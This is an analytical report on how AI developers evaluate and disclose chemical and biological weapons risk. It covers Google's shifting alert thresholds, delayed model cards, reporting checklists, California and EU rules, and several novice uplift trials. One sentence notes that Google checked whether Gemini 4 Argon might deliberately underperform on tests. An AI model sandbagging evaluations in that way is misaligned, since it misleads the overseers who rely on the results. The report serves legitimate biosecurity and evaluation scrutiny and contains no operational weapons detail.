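SecureBio has reviewed one of Anthropic's Risk Reports. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, which criticized the lack of independent assessment for that model, cites SecureBio's report in describing the kind of outside assessment it calls for, in which the assessor could also ask the company follow-up questions.

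SecureBio's assessment rules give it some protection against pressure. Developers can read a report before publication and identify confidential business information, but they cannot remove unfavourable findings. SecureBio discloses any funding and takes none that depends on the results. However, Anthropic consulted SecureBio on the threat model and used tests that SecureBio had written or helped to develop. This involvement makes SecureBio well qualified to judge the evidence, but perhaps less likely to question whether Anthropic chose the right threats and tests.

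A review of another part of the February report better shows what outsiders can contribute. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the testing organisation METR used five passages that Anthropic had redacted from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR found the section's argument inadequately supported but accepted its conclusion because of other evidence. Readers of the public report could not have made that distinction with much confidence.

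Even a very good review of the documents would probably have missed the classifier gap, because in February Anthropic presumably believed that its classifiers covered everyone without an exemption. Finding the gap would have required examining the systems themselves, and outside testers rarely choose what they examine. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* points out that companies often define the scope of the testing and have no obligation to act on the findings.

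### The scientists in the September report

Anthropic also looks for misuse among its ordinary users. Its *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026), published in September, included cases of scientists whose work with Claude could have supported biological weapons. Anthropic said it could not establish what the scientists intended. According to the Associated Press (2026), the company had blocked the malicious activity it identified, strengthened its safeguards and shared information with governments.

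The uncertainty about intent matters because much of the same research can serve defensive or medical purposes. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told the New York Times that the company did not know whether the research "was meant to be weaponised", but called it concerning that a military institution was doing gain-of-function research, which gives a pathogen new or stronger abilities. The newspaper's headline, *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, reflected this uncertainty. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* stated without qualification that scientists had used the models "to develop biological weapons".

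These cases are evidence that people with scientific skills want this kind of help from AI models. Susan Monarez, a microbiologist who reviewed the report before publication, told the New York Times that the report supported concerns about bad actors trying to use advanced AI covertly. These cases also suggest that developers should worry about skilled users as well as novices. A scientist at a well-funded institution is closer to the expert teams that Anthropic thought Mythos 5 could speed up.

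However, the cases cannot show how much uplift the scientists got, because nobody knows what they would have achieved with only journals and colleagues. Anthropic defines uplift in this report as "how much more harm was caused with AI versus without AI". That works for cybercrime, which has victims and losses to count. Research that has not led to an attack would show no uplift by this definition, even if the model had saved the scientists years of work.

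The number of cases is also weak evidence of how common misuse is, because Anthropic can report only what it detects. A contractor who misused Claude during the eleven-month gap would probably not have appeared in a report like this one.

Anthropic also told the New York Times that its 2025 tests had demonstrated that its older models could not yet meaningfully assist dangerous biological research. This claim is odd because Anthropic introduced ASL-3 as a precaution that same year. The two positions are compatible if "dangerous biological research" means advanced work by experts, since Anthropic had judged Opus 4 to be far from its threshold for such work. But the evidence for that judgement was fairly thin, so "demonstrated" is too strong.

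## What Google DeepMind, xAI, Meta and others have published

Outsiders can dispute how OpenAI and Anthropic interpret their tests because both companies publish a good deal about them. Other developers have often published less, or published only when people were already using the model. A company that does this never has to defend its interpretation while the release decision could still change. When a company publishes nothing, outsiders can't tell whether its results were bad, it tested very little, or it was just slow to finish its documentation.

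### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 and called it its most capable model yet. About two weeks later, Fortune (2025) reported that Google had still not published a system card. Critics said this broke promises the company had made to the US government and at an international summit.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), available by May, said that a detailed technical report would follow only after the 2.5 series was "made generally available". The fuller report came out on 27 June, three months after the model's launch. Google may well have run its tests on time and found nothing alarming, but this rule lets a company delay its safety report for as long as it labels a product "preview", even if the public is already using it.

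When Google published its biological and chemical scores, it compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that the model had improved but couldn't judge how good it was. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) added human experts' scores from other publications. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three. The comparison is unfair to the experts on the virology test, where they had to identify every correct option and the model had to pick only one. Even so, the baselines change the impression the scores give, and Google could have included them with almost no effort.

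Zach Stein-Perlman, who criticised OpenAI's explanation of its decision on o3, made the same complaint about Google in a 2025 comparison of the companies' reports. He argued that Google's conclusion did not follow from the results it showed, because Google did not compare the model with people or indicate what score would be dangerous.

### An alert below the threshold

Google calls its thresholds critical capability levels, and it sets a lower alert threshold for each one. Google DeepMind explained in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework that the alert should flag that a model may reach the critical level before the next round of tests. Google examines a model more closely if it sets off the alert. In the meantime, Google can acknowledge the warning and add safeguards without declaring that the model has reached the critical level.

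Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version of Gemini 2.5 that explores several lines of reasoning at once, was the first model to set off Google DeepMind's alert for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company wrote in its *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025), published on 1 August, that the model provided uplift "in some stages of some harm journeys" and that it needed further study to decide whether the model had reached the critical level. It released the model with extra safeguards, including monitoring use and acting against abusive accounts. The company's security already met the standard it recommended for a model at that level.

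This was a sensible way to handle an unclear result, and Anthropic had done something similar with Claude Opus 4 in May. But Google released the model while the question was still open and did not publish the details of the threats it had tested for. Outsiders therefore had to trust both the unfinished assessment and the internal safety case for the safeguards.

Three months later Google gave its answer in a report on the next model.

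| Model | Alert | Critical level |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, as reported in August 2025 | Reached | Undecided |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, as reported in November 2025 | Reached | At first not ruled out, then "not met" |
| Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | Not reached under the revised framework | Not reached |

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) attributes the verdict on Deep Think to "subsequent analysis" but does not describe that analysis. Gemini 3 Pro did significantly better than earlier Gemini models on LAB-Bench, with a notable improvement over Deep Think on Cloning Scenarios, and about as well as those models on SecureBio's virology test. Oddly, Gemini 3 Pro did not set off the alert, although the older Deep Think had.

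Google had revised its framework in September, between the two releases. The threshold applied to Deep Think covered models that could "significantly assist a low-resourced actor" and so substantially increase the ability to cause a mass casualty event. Under the new wording, a model reaches the critical level if it gives low to medium resourced actors uplift that results in "additional expected harm at severe scale". Google DeepMind (2025) said it had "sharpened" its definitions to identify the threats that most needed strict governance, and later described the new framework as better calibrated to real-world harm.

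The new wording isn't simply weaker, because it covers better-resourced attackers and no longer requires the help to be significant. What it does is move the decision further from anything a test can measure. Expected harm depends on how many people attempt an attack, how much the model raises their chance of success, and how many people each successful attack would hurt. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model raises the chance of success from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000 and that a successful attack would kill a million people. With ten attempts a year, the model adds

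10 × 0.0001 × 1,000,000 = 1,000 expected deaths a year

With one attempt every ten years, it adds 10. The model is the same in both cases, and Google could not learn from any biology test which number of attempts to assume. Google called its estimates of harm "highly uncertain" for lack of historical data. Expected harm is in principle the right thing to care about, but a threshold defined this way gives the company a lot of room to decide that a capable model falls short.

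Google also made the change after a model had reached the old alert threshold, much as Anthropic rewrote CB-2 after Claude Mythos Preview met its literal wording. In both cases, the newer model ended up below the threshold. Google kept its safeguards on Gemini 3 Pro anyway, and according to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro model card*, they remained active on the next model. The framework also has a category for models when Google cannot rule out that they have reached the critical level, and Google promises to protect these models accordingly. Anthropic dropped a similar rule in 2026.

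### The evidence on Gemini 3 Pro

Google's evidence that Gemini 3 Pro was below the critical level went beyond multiple-choice scores. Specialists tried to get help from the model at each stage of several attack scenarios, then compared its answers with a short summary of what was available online. This partly answers Vaccaro and colleagues' complaint that red-teaming usually has no baseline. But a summary written in advance is a poor substitute for a control group because it doesn't show how long an ordinary person would take to find and understand the same material.

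The specialists found minimal uplift, mostly time saved. Answers to Google's open-ended questions were generally accurate, but they contained little that wasn't already on the web and lacked the detail an attacker with modest resources would need. The lack of detail is good evidence of limited uplift, but the lack of novelty is much weaker evidence, because a novice who can't understand published material may benefit a great deal from a model's explanation.

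Outside testers reached similar conclusions. They thought the model could save time for technically trained users but had "minimal and sometimes negative utility" for others. Google also considered preliminary results from the eight-week laboratory trial with novices that the Frontier Model Forum helped fund, though the Gemini model in that trial was the older 2.5 Pro. The main tests used a slightly earlier version of the model, as with OpenAI's o1, but Google ran some further checks on the final version.

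### Tracked levels and Gemini 4

In April 2026, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* added "tracked capability levels" for risks that are "significant but not severe". Unlike an alert, a tracked level has consequences of its own. If a model reaches the one for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, Google must assess the risk that remains after safeguards before releasing the model widely. A model at the critical level also needs a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable. The outside analysis *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* observed that this was the only version of the framework to appear without a press release, though Google added a note about it to an earlier blog post.

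A tracked level resembles the warning levels that one critic proposed for Anthropic, except that Google has not tied it to a published score. Google can also move its alert thresholds after a model has crossed one, if it judges that the risk is acceptable and that the model is still far from the critical level. Google has a decent reason to do this, since an alert that every new model sets off is useless. But outsiders cannot see where the alert was before or after the move, so they cannot tell whether Google moved it to keep it useful or because moving it was convenient.

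Google also considers other companies' models when deciding whether to release its own. These models can't lower the uplift score, because Google measures uplift against a world without generative AI. But they can make a release acceptable, because Google reasons that its own release probably adds little risk if similarly capable models are available with few safeguards. Google treats the availability of such models as one of several considerations in an ordinary assessment, whereas OpenAI's comparable clause requires a public announcement when the company uses it.

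Google said on 30 September 2026 that it would withhold its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public for the time being, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Restricting a flagship model costs money, so the decision is some evidence that Google will act against its commercial interests. Google also published far more about this model than about its predecessors, including a flagship model launched in the spring of 2025 without a report. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), dated October, devotes about 12 pages to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, compared with roughly three for Gemini 3 Pro. Google assessed the tracked and critical levels separately and considered whether the model might recognise the tests or deliberately underperform on them. It also tested how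 well its safeguards against chemical and biological misuse resist jailbreaks.

### xAI and Meta

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 without a system card. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) is dated 20 August, six weeks later. In it xAI reported that Grok 4 had beaten human baselines on some biology tests, and described safeguards against requests that would make it easier to develop weapons. So for six weeks the public could use a model with expert-level scores, and nobody outside the company knew the scores or how well the safeguards worked.

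xAI's policy at the time also avoided much of the problem of interpretation. In its risk management framework of August 2025, the criterion for release was that a model should answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted requests. This has the advantage of being a number that outsiders can check, and it concerns what users can actually obtain. But no score on a biology test, however high, would stop a release under that rule. It is also lenient if attackers can keep trying. If a model answers 5% of such requests and each attempt is independent, somebody who rephrases the question 14 times has about an even chance of getting an answer (1 − 0.95¹⁴ ≈ 0.51).

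xAI has since become quicker and more systematic in its reporting. The *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), for a cheaper model, followed in September and mentioned filters on user input. The *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) has a separate section on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities, which xAI assessed under a new framework.

Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025 and let anyone download the weights. In the model card, Meta wrote that it had used expert-designed tests to find out whether Llama 4 could meaningfully increase attackers' ability to use chemical or biological weapons. This is the right question, and an uplift trial would answer it, but Meta published no scores, group sizes or cut-offs. Readers therefore can't calculate the tests' statistical power, or even be sure that the tests had a control group. Meta had given more detail about its Llama 3 tests the year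 before, in which teams of two spent six hours planning a fictitious attack, and had reported no significant uplift.

Clear reporting matters more for an open-weight model than for Grok or Gemini. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, call it "especially critical" for open-weight models because decisions to release weights are often irreversible. Yet open-weight developers have tended to publish less. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared eight companies, including two Chinese developers of open-weight models, DeepSeek (with R1) and Z.ai (with GLM-4.6). Both published information about their models' performance but no results on biological weapons. OpenAI's adversarial retraining of gpt-oss is the clearest exception among the big open-weight releases.

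How suspicious should anyone be of a missing result? Suppose that half of all results are worrying, and that developers publish 90% of the reassuring ones but only half of the worrying ones. A missing result would then be a worrying one with probability

(0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.25 / 0.30 ≈ 83%

But if a company publishes nothing regardless of what it finds, readers learn nothing from its silence and the figure stays at 50%. DeepSeek and Z.ai look more like this second case. Meta is harder to place, because it said it had done the tests but left out the results.

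Poor reporting by one developer also affects the others. If a rival has published no tests of its unprotected model, Google or OpenAI has to judge for itself how dangerous that model is before pointing to it to justify a release.

### What the reports usually leave out

McCaslin and colleagues consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies, then proposed STREAM, a checklist for what developers should report about chemical and biological question sets. A developer following it would report how many questions a test had, which version of the model took it, what safeguards were active and how human experts scored. The developer would also report what result would rule a dangerous capability in or out, how much time it had to interpret the results before release, and whether anyone seriously disagreed with the interpretation. If a detail is too sensitive to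 publish, the developer can show it to an independent body and publish that body's statement instead.

Reed and colleagues, who had all helped to write the STREAM checklist, applied it to the reports on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three reports predate the checklist, so the companies could not have followed it. At least one report met 16 of the 23 criteria in part or in full, but individual tests scored much lower.

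| Report | Criteria at least partly met for its best-documented test |
| --- | --- |
| OpenAI o3 | 11 of 20 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 11 of 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 of 19 |

None of the reports met the remaining seven criteria. None gave an example question, fully described how testers had tried to get the model's best performance, or stated concretely what finding would have proved the company's conclusion wrong. The last omission matters most to anyone worried about biased interpretation. Stein-Perlman raised the same objection to OpenAI, and it applied to all three companies.

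One of the smaller omissions hid an improvement. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a single-answer version of SecureBio's virology test, which made o3 look no more dangerous than o1. When SecureBio later used its harder format, in which the model must identify every correct option, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. The easier version had probably reached its ceiling. OpenAI did disclose which format it had used, and SecureBio had not yet published its recommendation to use the harder one, so this looks like an honest mistake.

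STREAM covers only the quality of reporting, so the counts in the table aren't a ranking of safety. A developer could meet every criterion with a bad test and a strained conclusion, though full reporting would make both much easier to catch. Scoring a report against the criteria also takes some judgement, although two analysts assessed most tests separately and the companies could object before publication. Google was the only company to give labelled confidence intervals for the virology test. Reed and colleagues chose these reports because they were among the most detailed available, so the typical report at the time was worse.

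### What the law requires

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers of the most advanced models to publish a safety framework that explains how they set and assess their thresholds for catastrophic risk. By the time they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. If they change the framework materially, they have 30 days to publish the new version and their reasons.

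A six-week gap like Grok 4's would be difficult to defend under this law. The law might apply less clearly to a preview, because it exempts access given mainly to develop or evaluate a model, but that exemption would be hard to claim for a product open to the general public.

SB 53 does little to control how developers interpret their tests. Developers choose their own thresholds and tests, and the law sets no minimum number of participants for a trial and no maximum acceptable uplift. It prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A developer could break the law by claiming that a model gives no uplift after a trial found a large one, but almost certainly would not break it by reporting "no significant uplift" from a trial with 25 people per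 group, even if most readers misunderstood the phrase.

Signing the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but it gives companies a recognised way to meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic signed, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Signatories must define measurable levels of risk and build in a safety margin. They must also send the EU's AI Office a report on each covered model, explaining why they consider the risk acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would invalidate that reasoning. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), written as if by an imaginary developer, illustrates what else compliance involves, including standards for qualified testing teams, adequate resources and independent assessors.

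The company still picks the levels and the margin, but a regulator can question its reasoning and ask for more evidence. The duty to state the conditions under which the reasoning would fail is close to the STREAM criterion that none of the three 2025 reports met. However, the full report goes only to the AI Office. Signatories have to publish just a summary, and only as far as necessary to assess or reduce the risk, so outside scientists may never see those conditions.

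## What trials run outside the companies' release decisions found

Outside scientists can run their own trials instead of relying on the companies' reports. No release depended on the trials below, so they are a useful check on how the companies interpreted their own tests. But they were not fully independent, because most of the researchers relied on developers for access to models, and one group took money from an industry body.

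### RAND's planning exercise

The oldest of these trials came out in January 2024, the same month as OpenAI's GPT-4 study. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) asked teams of three researchers to act as attackers and plan a biological attack. Three main teams worked on each of four scenarios. One team had only the internet, and the other two could each use a different language model as well. The teams had seven weeks, and each member could spend up to 80 hours on the plan. Eight experts then scored how workable the plans were on a scale of 1 to 9.

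Teams with a model averaged 3.30 and teams without one averaged 3.52, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.64). RAND concluded that planning such an attack "lies beyond the existing capability frontier" of language models.

Twelve teams are too few to support such a strong conclusion. A 95% interval calculated from the published scores puts the effect of having a model between about 1.2 points worse and 0.8 points better. The exercise could reliably have detected only a gain of about 1.5 points or more. One of the two models also refused so many detailed questions that the teams using it went back to searching the web. RAND tested models available in summer 2023, with their safeguards on, and did not name the models.

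A team's makeup seemed to matter more than whether it had a model. RAND added a team skilled at getting round safeguards, and it scored 5.24, the best of all 15 teams. But that score came mainly from the members' careful reading of the scientific literature, and their plan did not go through the formal review that lowered the other scores by more than half a point on average. RAND also added two teams that had models but little experience of biology or of language models, and they came last and third from last.

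RAND funded the study with gifts and its own income, and AI companies gave it access to the models. Of the 45 participants, 18 came from Gryphon Scientific, the firm that worked with OpenAI on the GPT-4 study. Walsh thought RAND and OpenAI might both have overstated their results, and quoted RAND's conclusion that language models "do not increase the risk" of an attack by a non-state group. RAND had no model to sell, so researchers can evidently read too much into a null result without a commercial reason.

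### Novices against experts on the same questions

By 2025 the best models outperformed most virologists on questions about practical virology. On SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, o3 outscored 94% of the experts on questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026). The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and might have done better with a whole day. The larger uncertainty is whether an untrained person could use the information a model provides.

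Zhang and colleagues tested whether models helped 57 people who had little or no experience of complex biology experiments. Ten of them, from fields such as English and philosophy, answered written questions over two months, alternating between access to models and access to only the internet. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and could program. Most of them did a single coding task, either with models or without. Participants with access to models could consult several, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The longest tasks allowed up to 13 hours.

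On the virology test, novices scored 5.1% with the internet and 27.7% with models, while experts scored 22.2%. Novices with models also beat experts on two of the other three question sets that had expert scores.

The paper's headline claim that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate needs a small correction, because 4.16 is an odds ratio. Odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. Novices with the internet were right about 5% of the time, so their odds were 0.05 / 0.95, or 0.053. Multiplying by 4.16 gives odds of 0.219, or an accuracy of about 18%. Novices with models were therefore roughly three and a half times as accurate. The published interval of 2.63 to 6.87 similarly converts to about 2.4 to 5.3.

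The study may exaggerate the benefit somewhat. Most of the people answering written questions were paid by the hour with no bonus for correct answers, so bored participants with only a search engine could easily have given up. The benefit also disappeared on one of the eight sets of tasks, a long virology problem, where people scored 53.4% with models and 58.2% without. Everyone working on that problem had received the key scientific paper, so perhaps the models helped on other tasks largely by finding the right source. But the researchers had accidentally left out part of the instructions, so this result is not very reliable. However, more skilful users would probably have gained more than these novices, who often did worse than the models alone.

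The paper's abstract overstates one finding about safeguards. It says that 89.6% of participants "reported little difficulty" in getting risky information, but according to the main text they only gave "no indication of difficulty", and some may have had trouble without mentioning it. The abstract's wording makes models look more dangerous than the evidence showed, unlike the wording OpenAI and RAND used, which made them look safer.

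Most of the paper's authors worked at SecureBio or at Scale AI, a company that sells data to AI developers. The paper does not name a funder.

### Ten people at Los Alamos

A pilot from Los Alamos National Laboratory, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, came out in December 2025. It tested o1, which OpenAI had by then replaced with stronger models.

Ten employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory attempted a harmless three-day procedure. Three of the five with o1 finished it at the first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. After a second attempt, four people with o1 and three without it had finished. If o1 had not helped at all, luck would still have produced a lead at least as large as the observed one about one time in four after the first attempt and half the time after the second.

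The researchers called the results "consistent with" uplift, but they are equally consistent with no uplift. Experts also helped anyone who got stuck, so most of the internet group finished, leaving little room for o1 to make a difference. The researchers recommended that future trials use a task that almost nobody can complete unaided.

The study's observations are more informative than its counts. In early sessions, the researchers used a version of ChatGPT with voice and video, which kept telling people to press a red button that the equipment did not have. Switching to o1 seemed to solve this, but its long answers slowed people down. Los Alamos paid for the study, and OpenAI supplied the models and some technical help.

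### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* describes a much larger trial from the summer of 2025. It gave 153 people, mostly undergraduates with minimal laboratory experience, eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. A group of 77 could use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers, and the other 76 had only the internet. Everyone received safety training and a four-hour lesson on using language models, but no biology teaching. The main outcome, which the researchers registered in advance, was whether a person completed three core tasks that used harmless materials but resembled the laboratory work of making a virus.

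| Outcome | Internet only | With models | Ratio (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All three core tasks | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Growing cells, one of the core tasks | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 (about 0.97 to 1.60) |
| All three core tasks, pooled analysis | | | 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35) |
| A typical task, pooled analysis | | | 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) |

Slightly fewer people completed the core tasks with models than without them. But only nine people completed them, and two more successes in the group with models would have put it ahead. The researchers had expected success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. Superforecasters (people with strong records of prediction) and subject experts also overestimated success, expecting 12% and 27% on average in a survey described in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*,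 by Parry, Williams and colleagues.

Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. At such a low success rate, detecting even a doubling of that rate with the 95% power that Vaccaro and colleagues recommend would take roughly 440 people per group.

After seeing these results, the researchers combined all five tasks in one analysis. They estimated that a person with a model would be 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task as someone without one, with a 95% Bayesian credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. If the assumptions of the analysis are right, the true figure has a 95% chance of lying inside that interval.

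That interval includes both 1 and 2, so the models may have made no difference or may have more than doubled people's chances of success. The researchers put the probability of any improvement at 85.5%, which leaves 14.5% for no improvement or a worse result. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the probability of more than a doubling is about 13%, so that outcome is about as likely as no improvement.

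Other results also suggest a modest benefit. For 21 of the 22 monitored steps, more people reached the step with models than without them, though the steps, like the five tasks in Marcus's coin-toss argument, are not independent of one another. People with models also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. Among those who attended nearly every session, 79.7% of people with models succeeded at growing cells, compared with 62.5% of people without them, a statistically significant difference.

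The organisers' summary, Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, says that models gave no statistically significant advantage on the most demanding measure but that the results suggest "a positive trend". This is fair, and OpenAI could have described its GPT-4 results in much the same way.

The researchers also differed from OpenAI in not correcting their statistics for testing several tasks, because each task measured a different skill and they thought a correction would be too conservative. After the trial ended, they made one task easier to pass. They did not yet know which participants had used models, so they could not have chosen the change to favour either group.

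Industry was fairly involved in this trial. The Frontier Model Forum shared the cost with Sentinel Bio and the Packard Foundation, and staff from six AI companies helped design and run it. A representative of the Forum sat on the advisory board that authorised publication. Preregistration and public analysis code limit how much this involvement could have influenced the result. One of the two senior authors, Luca Righetti, had criticised OpenAI's tests of o1-preview.

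The trial is relevant to the companies' decisions in 2025 because participants used o3, Claude Opus 4 and the Gemini 2.5 models. Anthropic had considered an uplift of up to 2.8 times in a real-world trial acceptable, and every interval in the table ends below that. This makes OpenAI's poorly explained decision on o3 look better in hindsight, though OpenAI could not have known the result when it released the model two months before the trial began. The results also suggest that tests based on written plans may overstate how much a model helps in practice, since Claude Opus 4 multiplied scores by 2.53 in Anthropic's planning trial.

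But Ho and Berg's cautions about supplied equipment and limited time apply to this trial too. Four in ten participants with access to models never uploaded a picture to ask what had gone wrong, so an attacker might also use the models better than they did.

### Why the two trials differ

Large gains on biology questions and small, uncertain gains in the laboratory can both be real. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, warn against directly comparing uplift figures from such different kinds of study. They conclude that current uplift is mostly in digital work, because physical work needs skills that models can't easily convey.

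That explanation is probably right but incomplete. A lack of manual skill would not by itself reduce the ratio between the two groups' success rates, because it lowers both rates by the same proportion. Suppose success requires both a correct plan and manual skill, and one novice in ten has the skill. If a model raises the chance of a correct plan from 20% to 80%, overall success rises from 2% to 8%, which is still a fourfold gain.

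The ratio between the two groups shrinks if people without models can catch up, and they had eight weeks to do so. They could see when their cells had died and try something else, whereas people answering a test question may never learn that they were wrong. Both groups also rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Suppose that after eight weeks 60% of the internet group and 75% of the group with models had a correct plan, and that one in ten of those people succeeded. Success rates would then be 6% and 7.5%, and a trial would need about 3,500 people per group to have even an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

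Participants with models requested their first materials sooner than those without, but were no more likely to request the right ones. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, analysed the participants' conversations for SecureBio and RAND and found that the models were frequently wrong. A novice has little chance of noticing such mistakes before an experiment fails. Participants seem to have noticed the problem eventually, because those with models thought them less helpful in week eight than in week two. Meanwhile, those without models became more convinced that a model would have helped.

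### The dispute over tacit knowledge

Why the novices failed matters because companies have cited the need for tacit knowledge to argue that their models are safe, as OpenAI did when it rated o1 medium risk.

In the RAND publication *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that safety assessments that rely on tacit knowledge may create "a false sense of security". They discuss a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out the complex chemistry needed to make an explosive. They questioned three models from 2024 about producing a live virus and judged the guidance accurate. They conclude that models can already guide "motivated users" to develop biological weapons.

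This evidence doesn't support a claim that strong. The models' guidance may have been accurate, but Brent and McKelvey report no test of whether a novice could follow it. One bomb-maker's success also doesn't show how many others tried and failed. In the eight-week trial, about 95% of the people who had newer models than these did not complete the core tasks.

However, the same trial suggests that tacit knowledge is not a reliable barrier. Five novices completed all three core tasks with only the internet. More than half of the internet group learned to grow cells, which the researchers had expected to be difficult because people usually learn it from a mentor. Many more people failed at a task that required choosing the right materials than at growing cells, although correct written advice would have helped a great deal with that choice.

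Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the simplest path to misuse requires only foundational skills. This is an expert judgement based on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience at SecureBio, not a measurement, though the results for growing cells fit it fairly well. Lack of skill seems to stop most novices, but a few get through. That is reassuring about an average person with a chatbot, but much less so if many people try.

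### Newer models and more experienced people

All of these trials tested models that are now outdated. The newest models in the eight-week trial, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, were available to participants only in its last few weeks. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 gave more accurate advice. If bad advice was one of the main obstacles, a repeat of the trial would probably find more uplift, but novices would still have to ask the right questions and carry out the advice. A null result from mid-2025 is therefore weak support for any claim about a model released in late 2026.

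There is even less evidence on experienced people. Nobody appears to have published a controlled trial that compares trained biologists working in a laboratory with and without a model. Chan and colleagues describe an AI system that helped junior researchers edit genes successfully, and experiments in which a laboratory robot assembled DNA correctly by following a model's scripts. These results show that AI can be useful in real laboratory work, and the robot experiments suggest that automation might replace some manual skill. But they do not show how much AI improved the researchers' results.

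Trained biologists can ask more precise questions than novices and are more likely to recognise a wrong answer, so a model might make them dangerous well before it makes novices dangerous. Anthropic's judgement that Mythos 5 fell short of its novel-weapons threshold depended on what teams of trained biologists could do, and Anthropic had only written work as evidence of that.

GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* recommends piloting trials with experts now and running randomised trials about every six months, separately from product launches, because rigorous studies do not fit commercial release schedules. According to the paper, a shortage of skilled staff is a bigger obstacle than cost. It also advises companies to develop safeguards before a trial shows they are urgently needed.

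The Los Alamos researchers suggested using a few large, slow trials to find the points at which a model helps people most, then turning those points into automated tests for each new model. Developers could run these tests in the days before a launch, but the tests would miss any new way in which a later model helped.

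## The argument that developers exaggerate biological risk

Models helped novices far more with written questions than with laboratory work, so a developer that judges danger mainly from written tests could be overstating it. Some critics think AI companies exaggerate on purpose, while Marcus, Righetti and Stein-Perlman made the opposite complaint. The critics' case has some merit because companies write and mark tests that outsiders can't inspect. Companies also treat a failure to rule out danger as a reason for alarm, and the public easily takes "we can't rule it out" to mean that the danger is real. The companies may also profit from the fear.

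### Who gains from alarm

A warning that a model could help make a weapon also advertises the model, because a model must be good at science to do that. In cremieux.xyz's *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone* (June 2026), an anonymous biologist accused Anthropic of "immaturely posturing" about its models' capabilities.

Critics have more often accused the companies of regulatory capture, or shaping an industry's rules to suit the companies already in it. In October 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made this charge against the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic (reported in Tech Newsday, *Meta’s chief AI scientist says fear-mongering could do more harm than good*, 2023). Two years later David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (quoted in Pietsch,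 *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, 2025). Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, called the attack "perplexing" (quoted in The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*). *Anthropic Armageddon*, a September 2026 opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, also suggested that regulation would entrench Anthropic and undermine its competitors.

Alarm could also justify keeping models closed, since a finding of danger most hurts developers that publish their weights. After Anthropic published a report on an AI-driven cyberattack, LeCun accused companies like Anthropic of using questionable studies to bring in rules against open models, The Decoder reported. In July 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, led an open letter urging Washington not to restrict open-weight models, and Anthropic was the only leading developer that declined to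 sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Google and OpenAI signed, although they too depend on selling access to closed models. A few days earlier, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) had noted that companies that sell access to closed models stand to benefit from more scrutiny of open models.

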